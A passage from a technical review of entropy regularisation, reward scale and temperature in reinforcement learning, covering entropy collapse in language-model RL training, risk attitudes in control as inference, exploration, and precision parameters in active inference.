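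The budget is ρH₀/(1 − γ), where H₀ is the usual negative target and ρ is a multiplier, so a larger ρ lowers the required randomness. On a simulated humanoid, the baseline algorithm scored an average of 10,829 over five runs. Raising ρ from 1 to 20 increased this to 11,455, separating the critics increased it to 11,786, and the trajectory constraint increased it to 12,542. With 17 action dimensions, ρ = 20 sets an average target of −340 nats per step, which only a nearly deterministic policy can reach. Part of the improvement therefore came from requiring less randomness. The best ρ also varied by task, and the experiments used 20 for two robots that fall over easily and 1 for the other six tasks.

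The paper criticises earlier methods for enforcing a uniform target in every state, but soft actor-critic constrains only the average across states. The paper's theoretical argument is also weaker than its experiments, since it shows that a smaller budget raises an upper limit on the return, but the return itself may not rise.

### Entropy collapse in language models

When developers train language models on mathematics and coding, a program checks each answer and gives a reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually measure entropy as an average per token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this training lowers entropy without any instruction to do so. Reinforcing successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set.

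In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed such a collapse in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its entropy dropped sharply within the first 100 training steps. They cite a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to earlier experiments, in which performance equals b − a·exp(H), where H is entropy and a and b are positive constants. Under this formula, performance improves only as entropy falls, so it stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

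Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve without losing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adaptive bonus that held its entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy collapsed. Entropy was a poor guide to performance across benchmarks, as its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Models whose entropy collapsed also became overconfident, giving higher probability to wrong answers as well as right ones.

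*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites results in which raising the sampling temperature during training, which adds no reward for entropy, only delayed entropy collapse.

### Advantages without a reward scale

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

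where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the numerator and denominator by c, and adding a constant cancels in the numerator. The reward scale has therefore disappeared before a developer adds any entropy bonus.

This removes differences in stakes between questions as well as the arbitrary unit. If a correct answer is worth 10 on one question and 1 on another, groups with the same pattern of successes still get identical advantages. A target entropy with a single α would preserve those differences.

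The normalisation also does not fix the weight of entropy relative to a correct answer. In a group of 16 with 8 correct answers, the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, a gap of 2. With 15 correct, they are +0.26 and −3.87, a gap of 4.13. A fixed entropy coefficient therefore weighs less against the difference between right and wrong when a group's results are lopsided. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and no reward signal counteracts the entropy bonus.

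### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how narrow the usable range of a fixed entropy coefficient can be. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with five coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.01. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005 and above, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. In another pair of runs with a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another, with all other settings the same.

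The team therefore set a target of 0.2 nats per token, about the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%. At each step, a stored coefficient rises by 0.005 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 if it is above. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. The coefficient changes by a fixed amount, unlike in soft actor-critic, where the change is proportional to the shortfall. In an experiment with four parameter updates per batch of answers, a setting where entropy had previously collapsed, the adaptive rule prevented the collapse and improved test performance. But entropy remained unstable, and the team advises against the method when there are many updates per batch.

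A target in nats may not transfer between models either. Zhang and colleagues found that the initial entropy varied widely with the model, the data and the sampling temperature, so they set the target to 40% of the initial entropy. They also gave harder questions a larger coefficient. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B-Base answered correctly on a single attempt after each kind of training.

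| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 20.5 | 18.5 | 62.8 | 82.0 |
| Tuned fixed coefficient | 23.4 | 21.9 | 63.9 | 86.1 |
| Target entropy | 29.4 | 21.4 | 73.8 | 89.4 |
| Coefficient by difficulty | 28.9 | 23.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
| Target and difficulty | 31.4 | 25.1 | 75.6 | 89.4 |

The entropy target beat the fixed coefficient on three of the four benchmarks. Adjusting for difficulty alone did about as well, with an average of 53.7 against 53.5, so the benefit of adaptation doesn't depend on holding entropy at a particular level. In a separate test on a 4-billion-parameter model, stronger bonuses raised accuracy on hard problems and lowered it on easy ones, and a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly on both.

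The best entropy level remains unsettled. Zhang and colleagues got their highest average at 40% of the initial entropy and worse results at 30% or less and above 80%. Jin and colleagues, using different models and data, held entropy near 100% and still saw improvement.

### When the bonus does not help

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found minimal gains from adding an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO. The paper also cites a result by Cui and colleagues in which changing the bonus's coefficient did not affect accuracy on some mathematics tasks. In one of Shen's runs, a constant coefficient kept entropy stable at first, but entropy fluctuated widely after step 200 and performance stopped improving.

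Shen's explanation is that a language model has too many bad options. An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform choice among all tokens, and almost all of them are wrong. When only one response is optimal, Shen's upper bound on the lost reward includes a term equal to the bonus coefficient times the response length times the log of the vocabulary size. With a coefficient of 0.001, 1,000 tokens per response and a vocabulary of 100,000, this term is 11.5, while a correct answer earns only 1. The bound can far exceed the actual loss, as can the similar bound for MaxEnt agents, so it doesn't prove that the bonus must do harm.

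A controlled test supports the explanation more directly. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were. When Shen computed entropy only over the model's most probable tokens, the bonus helped in the harder cases too. The Skywork team suspected the same problem when entropy stayed unstable under its adaptive rule. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also restricts the bonus, using a two-step mask, and reports more stable training.

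Developers can also keep entropy up without rewarding it. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can change in one round of updates, normally to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, which lets rare tokens that contributed to correct answers gain probability faster, and entropy rose during training. In the Skywork team's test, upper limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented collapse and improved performance, but at 1.28 entropy rose sharply and performance did not improve.

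*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two methods to hold entropy at a target. One adjusts such limits automatically, and the other modifies the advantages. Without either method, the paper's corrections to numerical errors were enough to reach state-of-the-art scores of 79% and 71% on the normal and challenge tests of AppWorld, a benchmark in which models operate simulated apps.

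## Does the scale of reward also change how an agent treats risk?

In some versions of control as inference, larger rewards make an agent more willing to take risks. Whether this happens depends on how the agent handles chance events. In a deterministic world, conditioning on optimality gives exactly the MaxEnt objective. In a stochastic world, an agent that conditions on optimality also changes the probabilities it assigns to chance events, so it overestimates how likely they are to go its way.

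### Conditioning on good luck

Let exp(V(s′)/α) be the probability that every step from state s′ onwards is optimal. An agent in state s takes action a, receives r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′. The probability that this step and all later steps are optimal is exp(r(s, a)/α) times the average of exp(V(s′)/α) over the possible next states. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by α gives

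Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α ln E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

A rule that computes the value of an action from the values of the states that can follow it is called a backup. This exponential backup averages exp(V/α) instead of the V used in the soft Bellman equation, so it gives the best next states more weight than their probabilities alone would. Levine calls it "peculiar" and warns that it produces risk-seeking behaviour, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even when very bad outcomes are likely.

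Suppose the agent chooses between a sure reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is 5.

| Temperature α | Value of the gamble | Forecast probability of winning | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.31 | 99.995% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 6.20 | 73.1% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 52.5% | 49.8% |

The agent prefers a gamble between 0 and 10 to a sure 6 at any temperature α below about 12.2. Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so scale alone can reverse the choice. At α = 100, the agent prefers the sure 6 to the gamble, but if the rewards are ten times larger, it prefers a gamble between 0 and 100 to a sure 60.

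The third column gives the chance of winning given that the gamble was optimal. The value of the gamble equals the average reward under these conditional odds, minus a penalty of α times their KL divergence from the true odds. At α = 10, the average is 7.31 and the penalty is 1.11, so the value is 6.20. Levine describes this as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far it shifts them. Larger rewards make that penalty relatively small.

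As α approaches zero, the value of the gamble approaches 10, however unlikely the win is. At α = 0.1, the agent values a one-in-a-million chance of 10 at 8.62 and prefers it to a sure 6. Very large rewards therefore lead the agent to plan for the best case. In a deterministic world they also lead back to ordinary reinforcement learning, as Levine remarks, but with exact conditioning in a random world they do not. At very high temperatures, the gamble's value approaches its expected reward of 5, but the agent then chooses almost at random.

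### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by letting the agent choose only its action probabilities. Chance events keep their true probabilities, so a trajectory's probability under a policy π is the product of the action probabilities π(a_t|s_t) and the transition probabilities p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t). The distribution conditioned on optimality is proportional to the product of the same transition probabilities and the exponentiated rewards. When the agent minimises the KL divergence between the two distributions, the transition probabilities cancel and only reward and action entropy remain. This is variational inference, because the agent looks for the closest match within a restricted family of distributions.

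The backup is then the soft Bellman equation, and the gamble is worth 5 at every temperature. The agent chooses it 47.5% of the time at α = 10, 26.9% at α = 1 and almost never as α approaches zero. Larger rewards now lead to ordinary expected-reward maximisation.

The restricted family usually contains no exact match. In the example at α = 1, even the best policy leaves a divergence of 3.03 nats, because no policy can make the coin land on the winning side. Levine finds it "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" that the repair departs from the convenient framework of probabilistic graphical models. The extra assumption is easy to defend, though, since the agent can't control the coin.

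### Which randomness each objective pays for

An agent that matches a desired distribution of outcomes, as in the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, instead maximises expected utility plus α times the entropy of the outcome. The desired distribution doesn't contain the environment's own probabilities, so nothing cancels the entropy of a coin toss in the environment. This agent values the gamble at 5 + α ln 2, which is 5.69 at α = 1 and 11.93 at α = 10.

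This agent takes the sure 6 when α is below about 1.44 and the gamble when α is higher. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering α, so it moves this agent from the gamble to the sure 6. It has the opposite effect on an agent that conditions exactly on optimality.

The next table compares exact conditioning, MaxEnt with fixed dynamics, and outcome matching at α = 10. Each entry is the value that the objective adds to the expected reward.

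| Source of randomness | Exact conditioning | MaxEnt with fixed dynamics | Outcome matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss in the world between two different outcomes worth 6 each | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| A coin toss in the world between outcomes worth 0 and 10 | 1.20 | 0 | 6.93 |
| The agent's own even choice between two actions with the same outcome | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0 |

MaxEnt with fixed dynamics rewards only the agent's own randomness. Exact conditioning also rewards environmental randomness that could produce an unusually high return. Outcome matching rewards any randomness from the agent or the environment that shows up in the outcome, but not random actions that don't affect it.

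### Entropy terms in planning as inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that several kinds of inference used for planning differ only in their entropy terms. In each, the planner chooses a distribution q over states and actions to maximise the average of R/α plus the log probability of the state transitions, plus an entropy term.

Marginal inference, which sums over all trajectories, includes the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, and the entropy of the action given the state. Removing all entropy gives maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP inference averages over the random states but commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. To match planning in a random world, which none of these methods does exactly, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues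 keep the entropy of the next state and remove only the entropy of the action.

The resulting planner chooses the policy with the highest α ln E[exp(R/α)]. It gets no bonus for random actions, but when α = 1 it still values the gamble at 9.31 and takes it every time. As 1/α approaches zero, the planner approaches ordinary expected-reward planning and takes the sure 6 every time. In the same limit, exact conditioning with action entropy makes the agent choose at random.

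Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 small artificial tasks, each ending in a single all-or-nothing reward. When the environment was very random, an approximate version of their planning inference chose better actions than even exact versions of the other methods. When it was nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than the approximation. Marginal MAP does worse in random environments because it picks a fixed sequence of actions, which can't respond to what happens. In another task, where an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react, a planner based on marginal MAP did so and earned 0.33, while the new method kept reacting and earned 1.

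On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, the new method matched strong existing planners in the four domains with little randomness and clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner in the other two. Even those two were only mildly random, with normalised entropies of 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the six domains did not include the conditions where the method had helped most in the artificial tasks.

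*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to place active inference among these methods. It removes the reward for action entropy from marginal inference and calls the result cross-entropy planning, which it equates with maximising expected reward. This equivalence holds only if the planner's forecast follows the true dynamics. If the forecast can depart from them, the theorem by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues gives an exponential utility instead, and the planner still overvalues the gamble even without the reward for action entropy.

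Nuijten and colleagues then add the entropy of the next state given the current state and action. They call this "risk-minimizing planning", where risk means the divergence of predicted states from preferred ones. The name is misleading if you think of risk as variance, because the added term rewards environmental noise. If its forecast follows the true dynamics, this planner scores the gamble at 5.69 when α = 1, as outcome matching does.

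The full active-inference objective also penalises states that produce noisy observations, and rewards information gain. An agent can therefore favour an action because its effect on the world is unpredictable, but avoid a state because sensor readings there are noisy. In three grid-world tasks, the full objective outperformed versions that left out either the planning correction or the terms for observations and information.

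An earlier paper, *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025), includes a combination called maximum-ambiguity planning, which rewards both random actions and random state transitions. In that paper, active inference adds only a penalty for noisy observations to this combination. The 2026 version also adds the information an agent expects to gain about unknown parameters. Nuijten and colleagues point out that the choice of entropy terms is separate from the choice of temperature. The temperature sets how sharply the model favours good outcomes, and the entropy terms determine what the agent does with that model.

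### Separating risk from temperature

A designer may want an agent that is nearly deterministic but cautious, or one that explores a lot without gambling. The Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, allows this. For distributions q and p, the Rényi divergence of order 1 + η is

D(q‖p) = (1/η) ln E_q[(q/p)^η]

and it approaches KL(q‖p) as η approaches zero. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, use it to compare a policy's trajectories with those conditioned on optimality, while keeping the true dynamics. With rewards and a temperature, their backup is

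Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (α/η) ln E[exp(−ηV(s′)/α)]

For small η, the value of a random outcome is approximately its mean minus η/(2α) times its variance. Positive η makes the agent risk-averse, and negative η makes it risk-seeking. The formula becomes the MaxEnt backup as η approaches zero and the exponential backup as η approaches −1.

At α = 1, the gamble between 0 and 10 is worth 9.31 when η approaches −1, 6.20 at η = −0.1, 3.80 at η = 0.1 and 0.69 at η = 1. The temperature is the same in all four cases, so the agent gives up the same amount of reward for action entropy.

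The scale of reward still matters, because the agent's attitude to risk depends on η/α. At η = −0.1 and α = 1, the agent slightly prefers the gamble to the sure 6. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the agent values the gamble at 93.1, compared with a sure 60. Also raising the temperature to 10 restores the original policy.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, find the same ratio in systems that change continuously. Their equivalence holds only if noise and control act through the same channels. The penalty on control depends on the temperature divided by the Rényi order, so a designer who changes the order to make the system more cautious also changes that penalty, unless the temperature changes in proportion.

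Ito and Kashima also prove that η has no effect when the dynamics are deterministic. A MaxEnt policy is still random, so its reward can vary from one run to the next, but the total that the agent maximises does not. The agent chooses each action with probability exp((Q − V)/α), so Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action. An action with a lower Q is less probable, and its larger −α ln π term exactly offsets the difference. The total therefore has no variance for the agent to avoid or seek.

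### Randomness and ignorance

The agent in the gamble knows the odds, but an agent that is still learning may not know what reward an action gives, and it can find out by trying the action. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that control as inference ignores this uncertainty. The model's "probability of optimality" comes from exponentiated rewards, and is generally not closely related to the probability, given the agent's data, that an action is the best one.

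One example has N actions and lasts for many rounds. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. The remaining actions all give 0.999. The best strategy is to try action 2 once and then stay with the better of actions 1 and 2. If action 2 gives −2, the trial loses 3 compared with action 1, so the expected loss is 1.5.

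Soft Q-learning, a MaxEnt algorithm, uses the average reward of action 2, which is zero. With 100 actions, it tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds at α = 1 and about once in 2.2 million at α = 0.1. Larger rewards have the same effect as a lower α, so they make the agent slower to discover an action that might give twice the reward of any other. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature, which is infinitely high.

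Their alternative, K-learning, averages the exponentiated value over the agent's beliefs. For action 2, this gives

α ln(½exp(2/α) + ½exp(−2/α))

which is 1.325 at α = 1 and 1.93 at α = 0.1. In the first round, the agent then chooses action 2 with probability 1.4% at α = 1 and 99.1% at α = 0.1. The total expected loss is at most 2.2. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, loses 2.

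K-learning uses the same exponential average that made the agent overvalue the gamble between 0 and 10. In that gamble, the agent loses an average of 1 by being optimistic each time it takes the bet, because the coin never becomes more favourable. With action 2, the agent loses 3 at most once and can use what it learned in every later round. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to explore when the agent has something to learn, but a mistake when it already knows the odds.

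O'Donoghue and colleagues also prefer the forward KL divergence here, because a policy that minimises the reverse divergence may never take an action that has some chance of being the best.

Longer tasks make exploration harder. In DeepSea, an agent on a square grid moves down one row at each step and incurs a small penalty for each move. It reaches the only positive reward by going right every time. Soft Q-learning failed to scale to large grids with either tables of values or neural networks, while K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well.

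A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023), describes a chain of L states with an unknown reward of 1 or −1 at the end. At each state the agent can continue at a tiny cost or leave for a state with no reward. According to the paper, soft Q-learning chooses evenly at each state, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end. That figure assumes the agent still has two actions available after it leaves. If it has no more choices after leaving, the L possible trajectories have nearly equal expected rewards, and MaxEnt makes them nearly equally probable. With 20 states, the agent then reaches the end about once in 20 episodes, compared with once in 524,288 if it chooses evenly at each state. The criticism still holds, because the example with one unknown action doesn't depend on this assumption.

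O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that MaxEnt algorithms are easy to implement and often perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. Levine's derivation is also still valid for planning once the rewards and dynamics are known. Nuijten and colleagues treat the Bayesian approach as complementary to active inference, because the Bayesian approach concerns uncertainty about values and theirs concerns uncertainty about the parameters of the agent's model.

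Tarbouriech and colleagues propose an algorithm, VAPOR, that sets a separate temperature for each state and action. The temperature is σ/√(−2 ln P), where σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward and P is the probability that the best policy visits that state and takes that action. With σ = 1 and P = 0.5, the temperature is 0.85. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies both σ and the temperature by ten, so the unit of reward is arbitrary again. As the agent learns an action's reward, σ and the temperature fall towards zero, so the agent stops giving up reward for randomness once it is certain of the rewards.

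## What does precision do in active inference?

Active inference has two parameters that work like inverse temperatures, and papers call both precision. Preference precision, written β here, sets how strongly the agent prefers good outcomes to bad ones. Policy precision, κ, sets how reliably the agent picks the plan it rates highest. Raising β can change which plan the agent rates highest, but raising κ can't.

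### Expected free energy

The agent forecasts the observations o that each policy, usually a fixed sequence of actions, would bring and compares them with its preference distribution C. If R(o) is the reward attached to an observation, the softmax gives

C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Z

The expected free energy of a policy π is then

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − I(π) = −βE[R(o)] − I(π) + ln Z

The averages are over the agent's forecast. I(π) is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world, in nats. A lower G is better, and ln Z is again a constant.

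In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) write G as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence between the states the agent forecasts and the states it prefers, and ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations each state produces. If the agent can see the state directly, ambiguity is zero and only the divergence remains. Minimising G is then the same as the outcome matching described in earlier sections, with 1/β in place of the temperature α.

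The agent picks each policy with probability

P(π) = exp(−κG(π)) / Σ exp(−κG(π′))

where the sum runs over all the policies it considers. Since β multiplies only the reward, an outcome with a reward of 1 is worth β nats of information, and the agent will give up 1/β units of reward for one nat. Policy precision κ multiplies reward and information alike, so it leaves that rate of exchange unchanged.

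### An informative action and a rewarding one

Suppose the hidden state has two equally likely values. The agent can look, which reveals the value but brings no reward, or it can gamble, which yields the preferred outcome, worth a reward of 1, with probability 0.8 whatever the hidden state is. Looking gains ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, of information. The gamble gains no information, but its reward contributes 0.8β. The two actions score equally when β = 0.693/0.8, or about 0.87.

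| Preference precision β | Action with the lower G | Probability of the gamble, κ = 1 | Probability of the gamble, κ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Look | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.87 | Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Gamble | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Gamble | 0.71 | >0.999 |

At β = 1 the gamble is ahead by only 0.107 nats, so an agent with κ = 1 chooses almost at random, while one with κ = 16 takes the gamble 85% of the time. At β = 0.5 the same increase in κ makes the agent choose to look more consistently.

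When no policy brings any information, only the product κβ affects choice, so a researcher who observes the agent can't estimate κ and β separately. When a policy does bring information, the two have separate effects. For example, an agent with κ = 16 and β = 1 takes the gamble 85% of the time, but one with κ = 1 and β = 16 takes it more than 99.99% of the time.

The break-even β also depends on what the modeller treats as a hidden state. In the example, the gamble's result is noise. If winning and losing are hidden states instead, seeing the result resolves 0.500 nats of uncertainty, and the break-even β falls to 0.24.

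When policies last several steps, changing κ can change the most probable first action even though the best sequence stays the same. This is because standard active inference chooses a first action by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it. Suppose one action begins a sequence with G = 0 and another with a G so high that its probability is negligible, while a second action begins two sequences with G = 0.2 each. The second action is more probable when κ is below about 3.5, and the first is more probable when κ is above that.

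Da Costa and colleagues connect these ideas to two kinds of exploration that psychologists find in people. Minimising G produces directed exploration, in which the agent seeks informative actions. Sampling from the probabilities over policies produces random exploration. In these terms, β controls directed exploration and κ controls random exploration.

### Infinitely sharp preferences

As β grows, reward dominates G. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite β, any action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps in which the agent already knows the reward function and the transition probabilities. If the agent can't see the state directly, the result also requires its inferences about the state to be exact.

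The theorem finds the best sequence at each finite β and then lets β grow. This order matters because if β were infinite from the start, C would give zero probability to everything except the best outcomes. A policy with an 80% chance of the best outcome and one with a 50% chance would both have infinite G, so the agent couldn't rank them.

A large finite β is enough in practice. Suppose the agent sees the state directly, there are n states, and each policy lasts T steps. The entropy of a forecast is then at most T ln n, so a policy whose expected reward is higher than another's by Δ has the lower G whenever β exceeds T ln n/Δ. With nine states, four steps and Δ = 0.1, any β above 88 is large enough.

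An agent that follows the best fixed sequence of actions may still earn less than one that reacts to what it sees. Suppose turning left leads at random to one of two rooms. The red button gives a reward of 1 in one room, the blue button does in the other, and the wrong button gives nothing. Turning right gives 0.6 whichever button the agent presses. Every fixed sequence that starts with left earns 0.5 on average, so an agent choosing among fixed sequences turns right, although it could earn 1 by turning left and looking at the room before pressing a button. For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues guarantee optimal behaviour from standard active inference only when it plans a single step ahead.

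A variant called sophisticated inference removes the restriction. It starts from the last step, computes G for each action in each possible state, and works backwards, assuming that the agent will minimise G at every later step. With infinitely sharp preferences, this is the same as backward induction, the textbook method for finding the best policy, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. The published version uses approximate inference, so this guarantee holds only to the extent that the approximations are accurate.

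Some preference for entropy remains even in the limit. Among sequences with the same maximal expected reward, the agent picks the one that maximizes the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity of its observations. Outcome matching therefore also rewards a random draw by the environment between two equally good states, even if the agent will have no further choices to make afterwards, so Da Costa and colleagues are too generous when they describe this preference as keeping options open.

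### Soft and hard preferences

Modellers usually specify the preference distribution by hand, and few have studied how its sharpness affects an agent that is still learning. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this effect in a grid of nine squares. The agent has four moves to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and only six of the 256 possible sequences succeed. It can see where it is but has to learn what its actions do.

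Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes. Each agent had either a hard preference, which puts almost all the probability on one square, or a soft preference, which spreads it out according to distance from that square. Some agents also had goal shaping, which marks out a route by giving each step its own preference distribution.

With goal shaping, hard preferences worked better. All ten agents with hard preferences succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, while agents with soft preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, both kinds of agent learned slowly, did much worse around episode 50, and then recovered to a success rate of at least 60% in most episodes. Agents with soft preferences were at the goal 15% of the time and those with hard preferences 14.2%, out of a maximum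 of 20%, because an agent can't arrive before the fifth and last step. With ten agents in each group, a difference this small is weak evidence that either kind is better.

Torresan and colleagues traced the failures to the risk term. When an agent has rarely tried a sequence, its forecast of where the sequence leads is spread over many squares. A spread-out forecast has a lower KL divergence from a sharp preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square does.

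Suppose a hard preference gives the goal a probability of 92% and each other square 1%. A familiar route that spends three steps on other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.9 nats. If the agent has no idea where an untried sequence leads, and so gives all nine squares equal probability at every step, the total is only 7.6 nats. The untried sequence looks better, although most such sequences fail. By the bound above, the familiar route has the lower risk only when β exceeds 15.8, which makes the goal about 7 million times as probable as any other square.

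The agent's ignorance therefore counts in its favour, just as randomness in the world does. Da Costa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Torresan and colleagues consider it a benefit because, along with the explicit information-gain terms in G, it pushes the agent to try unfamiliar sequences. The agents without goal shaping eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about how the grid works.

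Two other parts of the method kept those agents from failing more often. The policy probabilities included a second term that penalised unfamiliar sequences, and the agents chose actions by summing over policies, so a single overrated sequence rarely determined the action. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of β, because the soft preferences were less sharp and also encoded which squares were closer to the goal.

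### Inferring policy precision

A modeller can fix κ in advance, like the temperature of any softmax, but in many active inference models the agent infers it. The agent starts with a gamma distribution over κ, a standard choice for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. This distribution has mean a/b and log density (a − 1) ln κ − bκ plus a constant.

The log probability of a policy is −κG(π), leaving aside the normalising term. Averaging this over policies and adding it to the log density gives

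(a − 1) ln κ − (b + E[G])κ

which is another gamma distribution. Its mean is the agent's new estimate,

κ̂ = a / (b + E[G])

With a = 8 and b = 1, the estimate is 8 when the agent expects a G of zero, 4 when it expects 1 and 2 when it expects 3. The agent chooses more consistently when it expects its plans to bring about what it prefers. The policy probabilities depend on κ, and κ̂ depends on those probabilities, so the agent updates the probabilities and κ̂ in turn until both settle.

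The normalising term also depends on κ, and a later version of the rule takes account of it. In *Everything is connected* (2022), a paper on delusions, the estimate is

κ̂ = 1 / (b + Σ (P(π) − P₀(π))G(π))

where P₀ gives the policy probabilities before an update and P the probabilities after it. Precision rises when the update shifts probability towards policies with a low G, which happens when events are going as the agent planned. Adding the same constant to every G has no effect here, because P and P₀ both sum to 1. Under the earlier rule it would lower κ̂, so that rule needs a G with a meaningful zero, such as a KL divergence.

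In both rules, κ represents a belief about the agent's own plans. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* (2022) describes it as confidence that the chosen policy will produce preferred outcomes or resolve uncertainty. An agent with a low κ acts randomly because it has little confidence in any plan, and it can lose that confidence even if its preferences don't change.

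The agent's choices still have the form that an entropy bonus would produce, because the probabilities softmax(−κG) minimise E[G] − H/κ, where H is the entropy of the choice among policies. This is the one-step entropy regularisation of earlier sections, with a temperature of 1/κ, so it gives the agent no reason to seek out situations where it can choose freely.

Inferring κ also limits how much β affects the agent's choices. Suppose the agent sees outcomes directly and two policies yield the preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Under the earlier rule, with a = 8 and b = 1, the log odds of choosing the better policy are 9.0 at β = 10 and 11.6 at β = 100, and never exceed 12. Sharper preferences widen the gap in G between the policies, but they also raise the G that the agent expects from even the better one, which lowers κ̂. With κ fixed at its value for β = 10, the log odds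 at β = 100 would be 95. Like a target entropy, inferring κ makes the agent's consistency much less sensitive to the scale of reward.

In these models precision also affects perception. When the agent infers what state it is in, it gives extra weight to states consistent with its plans succeeding, and κ multiplies that weight. *The anatomy of choice* (2014) describes an agent with zero precision as perceiving without bias but valuing all its choices equally, and one with too much as tending to perceive what it hopes for. The paper compares these extremes to Parkinson's disease and the positive symptoms of schizophrenia, respectively, but only as heuristics.

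### A brain-imaging experiment

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain involved in motivation, movement and learning. According to the best-known theory, brief bursts of dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this error drives learning. Several active inference researchers have proposed instead that dopamine encodes policy precision.

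*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014) tested the proposal with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The study recruited 26 people and analysed data from 24. In each game, participants received an offer of 9–15 or 29–35 pence and could accept it or wait. If they waited, they might get an offer of 80 pence, keep the current offer, or lose everything. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and with each round losing everything became more likely and the 80 pence offer less likely. Participants trained for an hour beforehand so that the scanner would record planning rather than learning.

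The researchers fitted three numbers to each participant's choices: the shape a of the prior for policy precision (γ in the paper), a sensitivity to money (β here, κ in the paper) and a belief about how quickly offers are withdrawn. People with a higher prior precision waited longer on average, with a correlation of 0.45. But someone may instead wait longer because they think a withdrawal is less likely, and the fitted values for prior precision and the belief about withdrawal had a correlation of 0.61.

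The experiment provides little information about β. The prior was centred on 1, and the estimates for 21 of the 24 participants were within 0.01 of that value. The fit used the choices that could have shown differences in preference precision almost entirely to estimate the other two parameters.

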